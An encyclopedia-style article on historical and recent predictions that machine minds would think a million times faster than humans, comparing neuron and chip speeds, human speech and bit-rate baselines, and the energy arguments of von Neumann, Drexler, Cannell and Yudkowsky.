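# Predictions that machines would think millions of times faster than people

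## How thinking speed is measured and compared

Electronic parts work far faster than brain cells, and since the 1950s writers on computing have used the difference to predict how fast a machine would think. From the 1980s on, many of them predicted that a machine mind would run about a million times faster than a human one, and so would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A transistor in an ordinary processor can switch some two billion times a second, while a busy brain cell fires perhaps two hundred times, so the transistor is about ten million times faster. But a large language model on ordinary hardware writes perhaps tens of times faster than a person talks, a ratio several hundred thousand times smaller than the one between transistors and brain cells.

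### Brain cells, chips and language models

A neuron is a brain cell that signals other cells with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon to a synapse, the junction with the next cell. There the sending cell releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The receiving cell combines about a thousand such inputs on average and fires its own spike if the total passes a threshold. One round, from incoming spikes to outgoing spike, counts here as one neural step.

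A modern processor contains billions of transistors, which are electronic switches. They work in time with a clock signal, each cycle of which lasts about a billionth of a second or less. Engineers state clock rates in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles a second. Those rates rose for decades and then nearly levelled off. An online discussion, *Are Speed Superintelligences Feasible for Modern ML*, lists a base rate of 5.5 GHz for the fastest production processor and about 8.8 GHz for a chip run beyond its rated speed in liquid nitrogen, both from 2012.

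A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. To choose a token, the model runs through layers of arithmetic, each working on the output of the one before. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and normally yields one token. The next pass cannot start until this one ends, because it depends on the token this one produces.

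### Serial speed, throughput and copies

Serial speed is how fast one mind or program gets through steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the researcher Ege Erdil (2024) illustrates the difference with a model that needs about 20 milliseconds for a forward pass. The model can add only 50 tokens a second to any one answer, which is its serial speed. If the same chips work on a hundred answers during those 20 milliseconds, throughput rises to 5,000 tokens a second, but each answer still takes just as long.

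The number of copies of a model is separate from the speed of each copy, but operators can trade one for the other. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI development, estimates this trade-off for 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips running a very large model. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, and it assumes that the links between chips can keep up.

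Each person exists as a single copy and, at least in deliberate thought, thinks about one thing at a time. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why nobody can run a thousand thoughts in parallel.

Erdil thinks throughput is the more sensible measure for discussing what AI can do. Erdil argues that if all the world's AI systems perform far more arithmetic per second than all the world's brains, then machine cognition has become faster in an important sense. This is right for some purposes, because many copies can read a library quickly even if each one reads slowly. But copies give little help with a proof in which every line depends on the line above. The million-fold prediction was about a single mind following a single train of thought, so serial speed is the right measure for testing it.

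### The speedup formula

The speedup is how many times faster than a person a machine gets through the same sequence of thought. It follows from two numbers:

speedup = component speed ratio ÷ overhead per neural step

The component speed ratio is the chip's clock rate divided by the neuron's firing rate. For a 2 GHz chip and a neuron that fires 200 times a second, the ratio is 2,000,000,000 ÷ 200, or ten million. The overhead per neural step is the number of sequential clock cycles the machine needs to do the work of one neural step. Cycles that run in parallel count once.

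To derive the formula, suppose a thought takes a brain *N* neural steps, each lasting 1/200 of a second. A machine that follows the same sequence spends *k* cycles on each step, and each cycle lasts 1/2,000,000,000 of a second. The brain takes *N* ÷ 200 seconds and the machine takes *N* × *k* ÷ 2,000,000,000 seconds. Dividing the brain's time by the machine's cancels *N* and gives a speedup of 10,000,000 ÷ *k*. The speedup therefore doesn't depend on the length of the thought, and it doesn't matter that neither a single spike nor a single clock cycle is a complete thought.

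To think ten million times faster than a person, the machine would have to finish each neural step in one clock cycle. At one million times faster, it would have ten clock cycles for each step.

On the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI work, a single memory access takes longer than ten cycles. Erdil puts it at about 30 cycles for the nearest on-chip memory and 200 to 350 for the next level. If a machine made one 30-cycle access per neural step and did nothing else, its speedup would fall to about 330,000.

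An engineer who works on AI chips answered Erdil with a design that stays within the ten-cycle budget by giving every connection in the network its own circuit, so nothing waits for shared hardware. The engineer allowed one cycle for the multiplications in a layer and nine for everything else. If the brain runs at 1,000 steps a second, the design needs a 10 GHz clock to reach a million-fold speedup. Allowing for wiring faster than nerves lowered the requirement to 6.25 GHz, still above the 5.5 GHz of the fastest production processor in the 2012 figures. Erdil objected that so much silicon would cover a huge area, and that the speed of light would then limit any clock signal shared across it. The engineer proposed many small chips with separate clocks and optical links, but Erdil replied that delays between the chips would have much the same effect on the time per token. Neither had a working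 machine as evidence, and the exchange mainly shows how much specialised hardware a ten-cycle design would need.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate overhead from an observed speed. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is about 15 times faster than a person speaking at 150 words a minute. Dividing ten million by 15 gives an overhead of roughly 670,000 cycles per neural step, compared with the ten allowed in the prediction. Language models do not carry out neural steps, so this figure is only a way to express the shortfall in the same units as the prediction.

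The ratio of a chip's clock speed to a neuron's firing rate depends on which firing rate is used. At the engineer's figure of 1,000 steps a second, a 2 GHz chip is only two million times faster, so a machine thinking a million times faster than a person would have two clock cycles for each step. Cortical neurons average a few spikes a second, and using that rate would raise the ratio to hundreds of millions.

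### The human baseline

Comparing a person's speed with a language model's requires expressing both in tokens per second. The human figure usually comes from speech. *Public Speaking II*, a textbook chapter from the University of Minnesota, gives an average range of 125 to 150 words a minute and advises speakers to time a written speech at 150. At three quarters of a word per token, 150 words a minute is about 3.3 tokens a second, or 300 milliseconds a token. Dividing a model's serial speed by 3.3 gives its speedup over a person talking.

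The figure is a convention. Speaking rates vary widely between real conversations, and the average depends on how time is counted. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, analysed 2,438 English telephone conversations. Dividing both speakers' words by the elapsed time gave an average of 196 words a minute, with individual conversations ranging from 111 to 291. Removing silences and noises from the same recordings raised the average to 236. Dividing instead by the total length of each speaker's turns, including overlaps, lowered it to 164.

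Forecasters who estimate the speed of thought directly disagree by a factor of about eight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people think at 100 tokens a minute, a rough guess from the pace of internal monologue. *AI 2027* describes average model speeds of a few hundred tokens a second as around 20 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at roughly ten words a second. A model writing 100 tokens a second would be 60 times faster than Aschenbrenner's person, 30 times faster than someone speaking at 150 words a minute, and between 7 and 8 times faster than a person who thinks ten words a second. This disagreement makes it hard to compare two models' claimed speedups, but it is small compared with the difference between a speedup of tens and one of a million.

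The more serious problem is that a spoken word is not a unit of thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of language in people and machines, collects evidence that thought does not always depend on language. People with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still solve arithmetic and algebra problems and reason about what others believe. Adults who report little inner speech do worse on rhymes and verbal memory but equally well on other tasks. A person may also see in a moment, without words, what a model takes a thousand tokens to spell out. The baseline compares how fast people and machines produce language and should not be treated as a measure of how fast they think.

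### Ten bits per second

Human speed can also be measured in bits instead of words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They used decades of existing data on timed performances, from psychology laboratories to world records. For each performance, they estimated how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but pressing the same key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

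A fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists are much slower when they copy random letters, which suggests that finger speed is not what limits them. By the same calculation, a spoken presentation at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits a second.

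Blindfold cube solving separates perception from movement. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's closest measure of thought alone comes from the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty good questions can single out one item among about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker was choosing from about a million possibilities, or 20 bits, in the few seconds allowed, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

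The figure of ten bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. The rates listed for individual tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in half a second, with speech in 17 languages at 39. The speech figure is high partly because it counts sounds, many of which a listener could have predicted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares it with an estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words.

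The estimate of 10 bits a second fits the speech baseline well. At five characters a word, one bit a character and 0.75 words a token, ordinary English carries about 3.75 bits a token, so 3.3 tokens a second is about 12.5 bits a second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the typing and speech estimates also start from the pace of ordinary language. The essay *Ultra Instinct* (2025) instead equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, by assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and, in effect, treating them all as equally likely.

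Whether the limit covers silent thought is less certain. Meister says in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that it applies "even to pure thought". Zheng and Meister point out that people pursue one line of thinking at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. But their method needs a task with a recognisable right answer, so they leave out dreaming and dancing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, adds that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body on a fixed task. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then answers "true" or "false" has produced one bit, so the measured rate for that hour is close to zero however much thinking took place.

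The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects instead that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that keep a person standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Meister accepts that unconscious processing might run faster but knows of no demonstrated case. This dispute matters little for comparisons with language models, because those models imitate deliberate, verbal work. The mathematician's hour of silent reasoning matters more, because bits of behaviour do not measure such reasoning, which is what a fast machine mind would supposedly speed up.

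### Subjective time

Subjective time is time as a fast mind would count it, which equals elapsed time multiplied by the speedup. The table converts four speedups, assuming the mind runs continuously and never waits for anything outside itself. The token rates use the speech baseline, and the cycle counts use a component speed ratio of ten million.

| Speedup | Subjective time in one day | Real time for one subjective year | Equivalent tokens per second | Clock cycles allowed per neural step |
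|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 36.5 days | 33 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 53 minutes | 33,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 31.6 seconds | 3.3 million | 10 |

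## Von Neumann compares neurons with vacuum tubes (1958)

In *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the mathematician John von Neumann made one of the first careful comparisons between brain cells and electronic parts. He wrote the text in 1955 and 1956 for lectures at Yale, but cancer kept him from finishing or delivering them, and Yale published the manuscript after his death. Von Neumann found that electronic parts were far faster than neurons but were also far bigger and used far more power. He concluded that brains and computers would organise their work differently, but not that a computer would think faster than a person.

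### Speed, size and energy

Von Neumann compared neurons, which he took to be the parts of the brain that carry out elementary logical operations, with the parts that do this in a computer. These were vacuum tubes, the glass valves that switched currents in early electronic machines, and the transistors that were starting to replace them.

A neuron's speed depends on what counts as its reaction. A spike arriving at a synapse sets off a new spike within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs time to recover. After about 5 milliseconds an unusually strong input can make it fire again, and after about 15 milliseconds it responds normally. Von Neumann chose 15 milliseconds as the reaction time, because a part is useful to a machine only when it is ready for the next signal. He included full recovery time for the artificial parts too.

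| Measure | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Von Neumann's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, with recovery | about 15 milliseconds | a ten-millionth to a millionth of a second | artificial parts faster by 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Volume per part | a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | neurons smaller by 100 million to 1 billion |
| Power per part | a billionth of a watt | 0.1 watt (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | neurons thriftier by 100 million to 1 billion |

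The speed ratio would have been much smaller if it had been defined by the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, with the artificial parts only a few hundred to a few thousand times faster. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain*, a commentary on his work, compares 5 milliseconds for a neuron with a thousandth of a millisecond for a machine part, a ratio of 5,000.

Von Neumann calculated the figures for size and power by division. A brain of about one litre, running on about 10 watts, holds about ten billion neurons. A few thousand transistors, packed as closely as engineers could then manage, took up at least a cubic foot. The power ratio is less exact than it looks in the table, since a tube running on 10 watts used ten billion times as much power as a neuron.

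Von Neumann then divided the neurons' advantage in size by their disadvantage in speed. He concluded that a brain performs about 10,000 times more elementary actions than a machine of the same volume or power. For example, ten watts would run a hundred transistors, which perform 100 million actions a second at a million each. The same power runs ten billion neurons, which perform about 670 billion actions a second if each acts once every 15 milliseconds. That is nearly 7,000 times as many. He added that this count might undervalue the brain. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of its inputs, the synapses should be counted instead, which raises the number of parts by a factor of 10 to 100.

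### Parallel brains and serial machines

The first of von Neumann's three conclusions, the 10,000-fold advantage, concerns throughput. The second concerns how each kind of system is best organised. He inferred that an efficient brain, with its many slow parts, will take in and process as many items as it can at once, while a machine with few but fast parts will do better to handle them one at a time, or at least only a few at a time.

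His third conclusion, which limited the other two, was that parallel and serial work are not freely interchangeable, because some operations need the results of others. Adding parts does not help with such a chain unless someone finds a different method for the whole problem. A parallel procedure can usually be made serial, but the machine must then store early results while it works through the rest. Von Neumann therefore expected machines to make heavier demands on memory than brains do. He also recognised that his 10,000-fold figure would be a fair overall score only if parallel and serial work could replace each other without loss.

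Memory was already slower than logic. The magnetic memories of the mid-1950s took 5 to 15 microseconds to deliver a number, while a transistor switched in about one microsecond. Waiting for memory still slows language models on today's chips.

Von Neumann supplied the speedup formula's component speed ratio, 10,000 to 100,000, but not its overhead per neural step. His other figures show how large that overhead could be. Suppose a strictly serial machine imitated a brain neuron by neuron and needed only one action per neuron at each step. It would have to perform ten billion actions in a row for every neural step. Even with parts that react in a ten-millionth of a second, that would take 1,000 seconds, compared with 15 milliseconds in the brain, so the machine would run about 67,000 times slower than the brain.

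Von Neumann described Alan Turing's proof that one computing machine can imitate any other, given suitable instructions. But the imitating machine may need many operations to carry out a single instruction of the other machine, so the proof does not establish how fast the imitation would run.

Von Neumann expected that within ten years electronic parts would react in a hundred-millionth to a billionth of a second. That is 1.5 million to 15 million times faster than the 15 milliseconds he gave for a neuron. Later writers used these larger numbers too, but he did not use them to predict the speed of thought.

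### Why the brain works in few steps

Forewords to later editions credit von Neumann with reasoning that neurons are too slow for the brain to run through long sequences of steps. In the book itself, he argues mainly from precision. Nerves signal a quantity by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, which conveys a number to two or three decimal places at best. Computers of the time needed ten or twelve places because errors grow during a long calculation. If each operation enlarges an earlier error by 5 per cent, 425 operations in a row enlarge it a billion times.

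A system accurate to only two or three places could not do a calculation of that length reliably. Von Neumann concluded that the brain's methods must have little "logical depth", meaning few operations in sequence. His example was the retina, which uses only three successive synapses to substantially reorganise the image that falls on it.

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard reached a similar conclusion by timing people. Both worked on connectionism, an approach to artificial intelligence that uses networks of simple units modelled loosely on neurons. Feldman (1984) called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious biological limit on theories of thought in *Computational Constraints from Biology*.

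Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the calculation. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step. At 5 milliseconds a step,

500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds = 100 steps

The brain recognises the picture in about a hundred sequential steps. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for similar tasks and were much less general. The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, applied the same limit to memory retrieval, speech and the understanding of sentences, and concluded that the brain must use very many units at once.

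The figure of 100 steps is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The half-second holds 33 steps at von Neumann's 15 milliseconds per step, and 500 at one millisecond. The limit also applies only to quick acts. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, so the argument does not show that all human thought is limited to about 100 sequential steps.

A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong raises two objections. The first is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print", for example, is one action for the user but a long series for the computer. The second is that conventional AI programs need not run serially. Neither objection affects the timing, but the first matters a great deal for predictions of machine speed. The hundred steps are few partly because a neuron combines a thousand or so inputs in one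 step, while a serial machine has to handle them one after another.

Feldman and colleagues' software called a separate function for every unit and every link in a network. One of their examples modelled how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The network had only 26 units and 138 links, yet one round of updates on a single processor required at least 164 function calls in a row.

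Their figures also allow a rough estimate of speedup, which they did not make. They put electronic switching at a million times faster than neural switching. If a program took one million steps where the brain takes a hundred, it used 10,000 steps for each neural step. Dividing a million by 10,000 makes the program 100 times faster than the brain. This estimate is generous because it treats every program step as a single switching operation.

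Building the network in hardware would avoid the long series of function calls, but Feldman and colleagues considered the limited number of connections on a chip a more serious problem for artificial systems than the number of steps. Each neuron can connect to thousands of others, whereas an element on a conventional chip of the 1980s rarely fed even six.

### Good and Solomonoff on machine speed

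In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. According to a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he expected computers to gain "a pulse repetition speed advantage of say a million over the brain". This ratio compares component speeds, though it is easy to mistake for a prediction of thinking speed. Good thought that even with this advantage the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His reasoning is close to von Neumann's, but his ratio is larger.

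In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, estimated how many machines of human capacity money could buy. He gave no figure for how fast a single machine would think. Hardware to match one brain cost perhaps 10 million dollars in 1985, and the price was halving about every four years. At that rate, the price of ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would fall from 100 billion dollars to 100 million in forty years.

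From that point the machines would speed up the fall in prices. Solomonoff described this with two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, including both people and machines, with the original human community counted as 1. *R* is the yearly spending on machines, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *A* is a constant that reproduces the four-year halving when *c* stays at 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, which in turn adds more researchers. If spending is 10 million dollars a year, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

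In Solomonoff's illustration, a community a hundred times larger might produce a century of inventions in one year. This gain in throughput comes from the number of researchers and how well they share ideas, so it would be possible even if no single machine thought faster than a person.

### The Churchlands' update

In 2000 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland updated von Neumann's comparison in a foreword to his book. They put a neuron at about 100 operations a second and a new desktop computer at almost a billion, which raised the ratio of component speeds to about ten million. They wrote that the brain would be a "computational tortoise" if it worked like an ordinary serial computer.

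The Churchlands then counted the brain's parallel operations. About 100 trillion synapses, each active perhaps 100 times a second, perform 10 million billion operations a second. The desktop computer managed a billion. By this count the brain was ahead by a factor of ten million, the same factor by which it was behind in serial speed. They concluded that the brain makes up for its slow parts by doing many operations at once, and that it is a "massively parallel analog" machine rather than a serial digital one. Understanding Society objects that von Neumann credited parallelism and made no strong claim for analog processing, in which signals vary continuously. The book supports that reading, since von Neumann called the nervous system primarily digital while allowing that it might have analog features.

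But the Churchlands also argued, as von Neumann had not, that engineers could build electronic networks as parallel as the brain, and that these would run about a million times faster. A synapse-for-synapse electronic copy of someone's brain could do a year's thinking in thirty seconds and a lifetime's in half an hour. The engineer Eric Drexler had published the same million-fold factor in 1986.

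The Churchlands did not explain how a machine would keep to the ten clock cycles per neural step that this speedup allows. The only reason they gave for the speedup was that the machine's parts would be electronic instead of biochemical. A separate circuit for every synapse would remove the long queue of operations that slows a serial machine, but it would face the same signal delays that Erdil pointed out in the chip engineer's similar design. The Churchlands also warned that existing artificial networks were crude approximations and that real synapses and neurons behave in subtler and more varied ways. If a faithful copy has to reproduce that behaviour, each neural step will take more work, and it will be harder to keep to ten cycles.

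## Drexler's electronic brain, a million times faster (1986)

Drexler worked out the million-fold speedup in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom. He expected molecule-sized machines called assemblers to do this, and in chapter 5 he asked how fast a mind could run on hardware they made. Good's million-fold figure compared only the speed of the parts, but Drexler also described a machine that might use fast parts to think fast.

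### Switches and wires

Drexler compared the switches and wiring of brains with those of electronics. A synapse responds to a signal in thousandths of a second, while the experimental electronic switches of the 1980s responded in about ten trillionths of a second, a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, while electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light.

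A synapse can't respond until a signal reaches it, so a brain's speed depends on both travel time and response time. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal takes a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. An electronic signal covers the same distance in a billionth of a second, and the switch at the end responds in a hundredth of that time. Drexler concluded that a brainlike electronic device would run about a million times faster than a brain, with its speed limited by how long signals take to travel through its wiring.

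In the speedup formula, the component speed ratio is 100 million and the overhead is about 100 switching times per neural step. The machine spends nearly all of that overhead waiting for signals to arrive, so faster switches would barely help. Ralph Merkle, another early writer on nanotechnology, similarly argues in *Brain limits* that getting a signal from one switch to the next becomes a major issue as switches become faster and smaller.

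Drexler estimated that a structure similar to the brain could fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A brain is about the size of a ten-centimetre cube, so the smaller device would have shorter wires, and signals would travel about a tenth as far. Combined with the faster signals, the shorter distance gave a speedup of more than ten million times.

The larger figure is less certain. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware, points out in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that sending fast signals over long distances requires thick, low-resistance wires. A designer who thins the wires to save space may therefore lose some of the speed that the smaller size was meant to provide.

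### One device for every synapse

Drexler considered direct comparisons between ordinary computers and brains almost useless. His estimate of a millionfold speedup applies only to hardware with a separate device for every synapse, all working at once. Von Neumann's strictly serial machine, by contrast, would have been far slower than a brain.

Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and over longer periods they form and vanish, which is part of how a brain learns. To reproduce these changes, Drexler gave each electronic switch its own tiny mechanical computer, along with machinery that could rebuild the switch under the computer's control. At a million-fold speedup, a change that takes a synapse one second would have to finish in a millionth of a second, and an hour's growth in less than four thousandths of a second.

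In the book's notes, Drexler allowed for about a quadrillion synapses (10<sup>15</sup>). He gave each mechanical computer a volume of 0.0003 cubic microns, for a total of 0.3 cubic centimetres, and set aside the same volume for their memory. The wires would take up about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre.

Conventional chips fall far short of Drexler's electronic brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell writes that a large modern processor has almost 100 billion transistors. Supplying even one transistor for each synapse in Drexler's count would take about 10,000 such chips, and signals between them would have to travel much further than ten centimetres. Some chip designers have since given each connection in a language model its own silicon, but for much smaller networks.

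### A mind the size of a coffee mug

Drexler thought only cooling might hold such machines to lower speeds, so he described a cautious design that would run a million times faster than a brain and give off a million times as much heat. It was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of channels lined with circuits. Cables would supply 15 megawatts of electricity, and three tonnes of water a minute would flow through the channels to carry the heat away. Every ten seconds, the machine would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year.

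The last figure is easy to check. At a million-fold speedup, ten seconds of real time is ten million seconds of subjective time, or 2,778 hours, which is about 347 eight-hour working days. An engineer who works 250 such days a year puts in 2,000 hours, which the machine would complete in 7.2 seconds. Drexler's figure assumes that the machine runs without breaks, and it covers only thinking, since physical experiments would not speed up.

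The machine's 15 megawatts is a million times the power of a brain that runs on 15 watts. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives one figure above that for the brain and one below it, 20 watts from a calculation by Karlheinz Meier and Merkle's 10 watts of usable energy. Drexler's machine performs each operation a million times faster than a brain but uses the same amount of energy on it. A year's engineering therefore takes about 42 kilowatt-hours at either speed, which costs about four dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

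The cooling figure is also consistent. Fifteen megawatts for one minute is 900 million joules, enough to heat three tonnes of water by about 72 °C, from room temperature almost to boiling. If the block has a volume of 400 cubic centimetres, however, each cubic centimetre gives off nearly 40 kilowatts, as much as a dozen electric kettles. The water would have to flow at about ten metres a second through a pipe eight centimetres wide. The arithmetic shows that water could absorb the heat, but not that anyone could build channels fine enough to collect it from every circuit.

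Drexler suggested in the notes that his assumption about energy might be too pessimistic, because he saw no reason to think neurons were near the limits of efficiency. Cannell and his critics later argued about whether they are.

### Why the brain is slow

Cannell starts from almost the same numbers as Drexler. In *Brain Efficiency*, he puts the maximum firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 spikes a second and the fastest nerve signals at 100 metres a second, both about a million times slower than their equivalents in a computer. He thinks evolution produced such a slow machine probably because slowness saves energy.

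Neurons work at about 0.07 volts, compared with about one volt in a chip, but Cannell estimates that electronic circuits at the brain's voltage could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage only partly explains the brain's speed. The obstacle is power, which rises in proportion to speed because every operation uses energy. A machine equivalent to the brain would need 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. The last figure is close to Drexler's 15 megawatts but does not independently confirm it, because both men multiplied a brain's power consumption by a million.

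Cannell adds that a 10-megawatt machine the size of a brain would be far hotter than the surface of the sun. This assumes the machine loses heat only by radiating it from its surface. Drexler's block has water running through it, so the comparison shows why the machine needs cooling but does not rule out the design.

A designer limited to 10 watts also has to choose between memory and speed. Moving stored information takes energy, so the same power can support slow use of a very large memory or fast use of a small one. Cannell thinks the large memory is more useful to an animal that learns. He estimates that the brain's synapses store roughly five bits each, or about 10<sup>15</sup> bits in total, and that a lifetime of sensory input, well compressed, comes to about the same amount. A learner with a small memory would lose most of its experience, however fast it thought. Both estimates are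 rough, and their agreement doesn't show that the brain stores its experience in this way.

The location of memory matters as much as its size. In a brain, each synapse both stores and applies the strength of its connection, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, keeps most connection strengths in separate memory about three centimetres away. Cannell calculates that fetching the strengths for a brain-sized network once would take almost 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 fetches a second. A mind running a million times faster would need 300 gigawatts, about a tenth of the total energy use of the United States, which a commenter on a later essay of Cannell's puts at 3,300 gigawatts. Using one device per synapse, as Drexler's condition requires, therefore saves energy as well as time.

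Adding conventional chips mainly raises throughput. Cannell estimated that one 2021 graphics processor could do a brain's arithmetic at the brain's own speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand of them together could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at about human speed.

Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. He argues that brains already use close to the smallest possible number of steps. He supports this with the connectionists' hundred-step argument, estimating that recognising a complex scene takes a dozen to a hundred steps. The evidence comes from vision, and Cannell extends it to other thinking because he considers the cortex, the brain's outer layer, a single general learning system. This evidence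 gives less reason to think that people take the shortest possible route through an hour-long proof.

None of this contradicts Drexler, because Cannell's conclusion compares two machines with the same clock rate, and Drexler proposed an artificial brain with a much higher one.

### How much energy a thought needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to cause human extinction, argued in late 2021 that brains waste nearly all their energy. Cannell quotes the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of every stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. If engineers could remove all that waste, a brain running a million times faster would need about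 20 watts, twice Cannell's figure for an ordinary brain.

The limit in question is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the result is about 0.02 electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt. The brain uses far more energy per operation. Cannell estimates that its synapses perform about 100 trillion operations a second on 10 watts, or roughly 600,000 electronvolts per operation.

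Cannell replies that a synaptic operation involves much more than erasing a bit. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. Random noise makes a small flow imprecise, so a precise multiplication needs many particles. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that accuracy to eight bits takes about 100,000, roughly the number of ions that cross at a typical synapse. On this view, many of the ions that Yudkowsky counted as waste are needed for precision. Cannell estimates that the whole brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses and about the same for its wiring.

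A physics-minded critic writing as DaemonicSigil answered in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with noisy flows of particles. A digital circuit could multiply two eight-bit numbers using as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Reliability need not take more energy either, because a machine can recover part of the energy it uses to represent a bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

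Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That concession settles much of the dispute about physics. The thermodynamic limit allows computers to use far less energy, but nobody has shown how to build a brain-sized machine that does so.

The usual proposal for saving energy is to use reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so can recover most of their energy. But *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* lists lower speed, larger size and less tolerance of noise among their drawbacks. Saving energy this way would therefore give up some of the speed that a fast mind needs the energy for.

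The next table multiplies each estimate of a brain's power by a million.

| Basis of the estimate | Power at human speed | Power at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network with its memory three centimetres away (Cannell) | 300 kilowatts | 300 gigawatts |
| Drexler's design, with a brain's energy per operation | 15 watts | 15 megawatts |
| Cannell's minimum for synapses and wiring | 0.2 to 2 watts | 0.2 to 2 megawatts |
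| Yudkowsky's thermodynamic limit, applied to a 10-watt brain | 0.00002 watts | 20 watts |

Yudkowsky also argued that general intelligence should take fewer total operations on hardware that can run a billion operations a second in sequence than in a brain, which can run only a hundred. Cannell objects that a purely serial processor wastes most of its transistors. In one clock cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can either advance a serial program by one operation or do tens of thousands of multiplications at once.

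Von Neumann's point that some operations must wait for others supports Yudkowsky, while the success of neural networks on highly parallel chips supports Cannell. Neither Yudkowsky nor Cannell estimated how many operations a serial design would save, so their disagreement does not change any figure in the table.

### A builder with a power station

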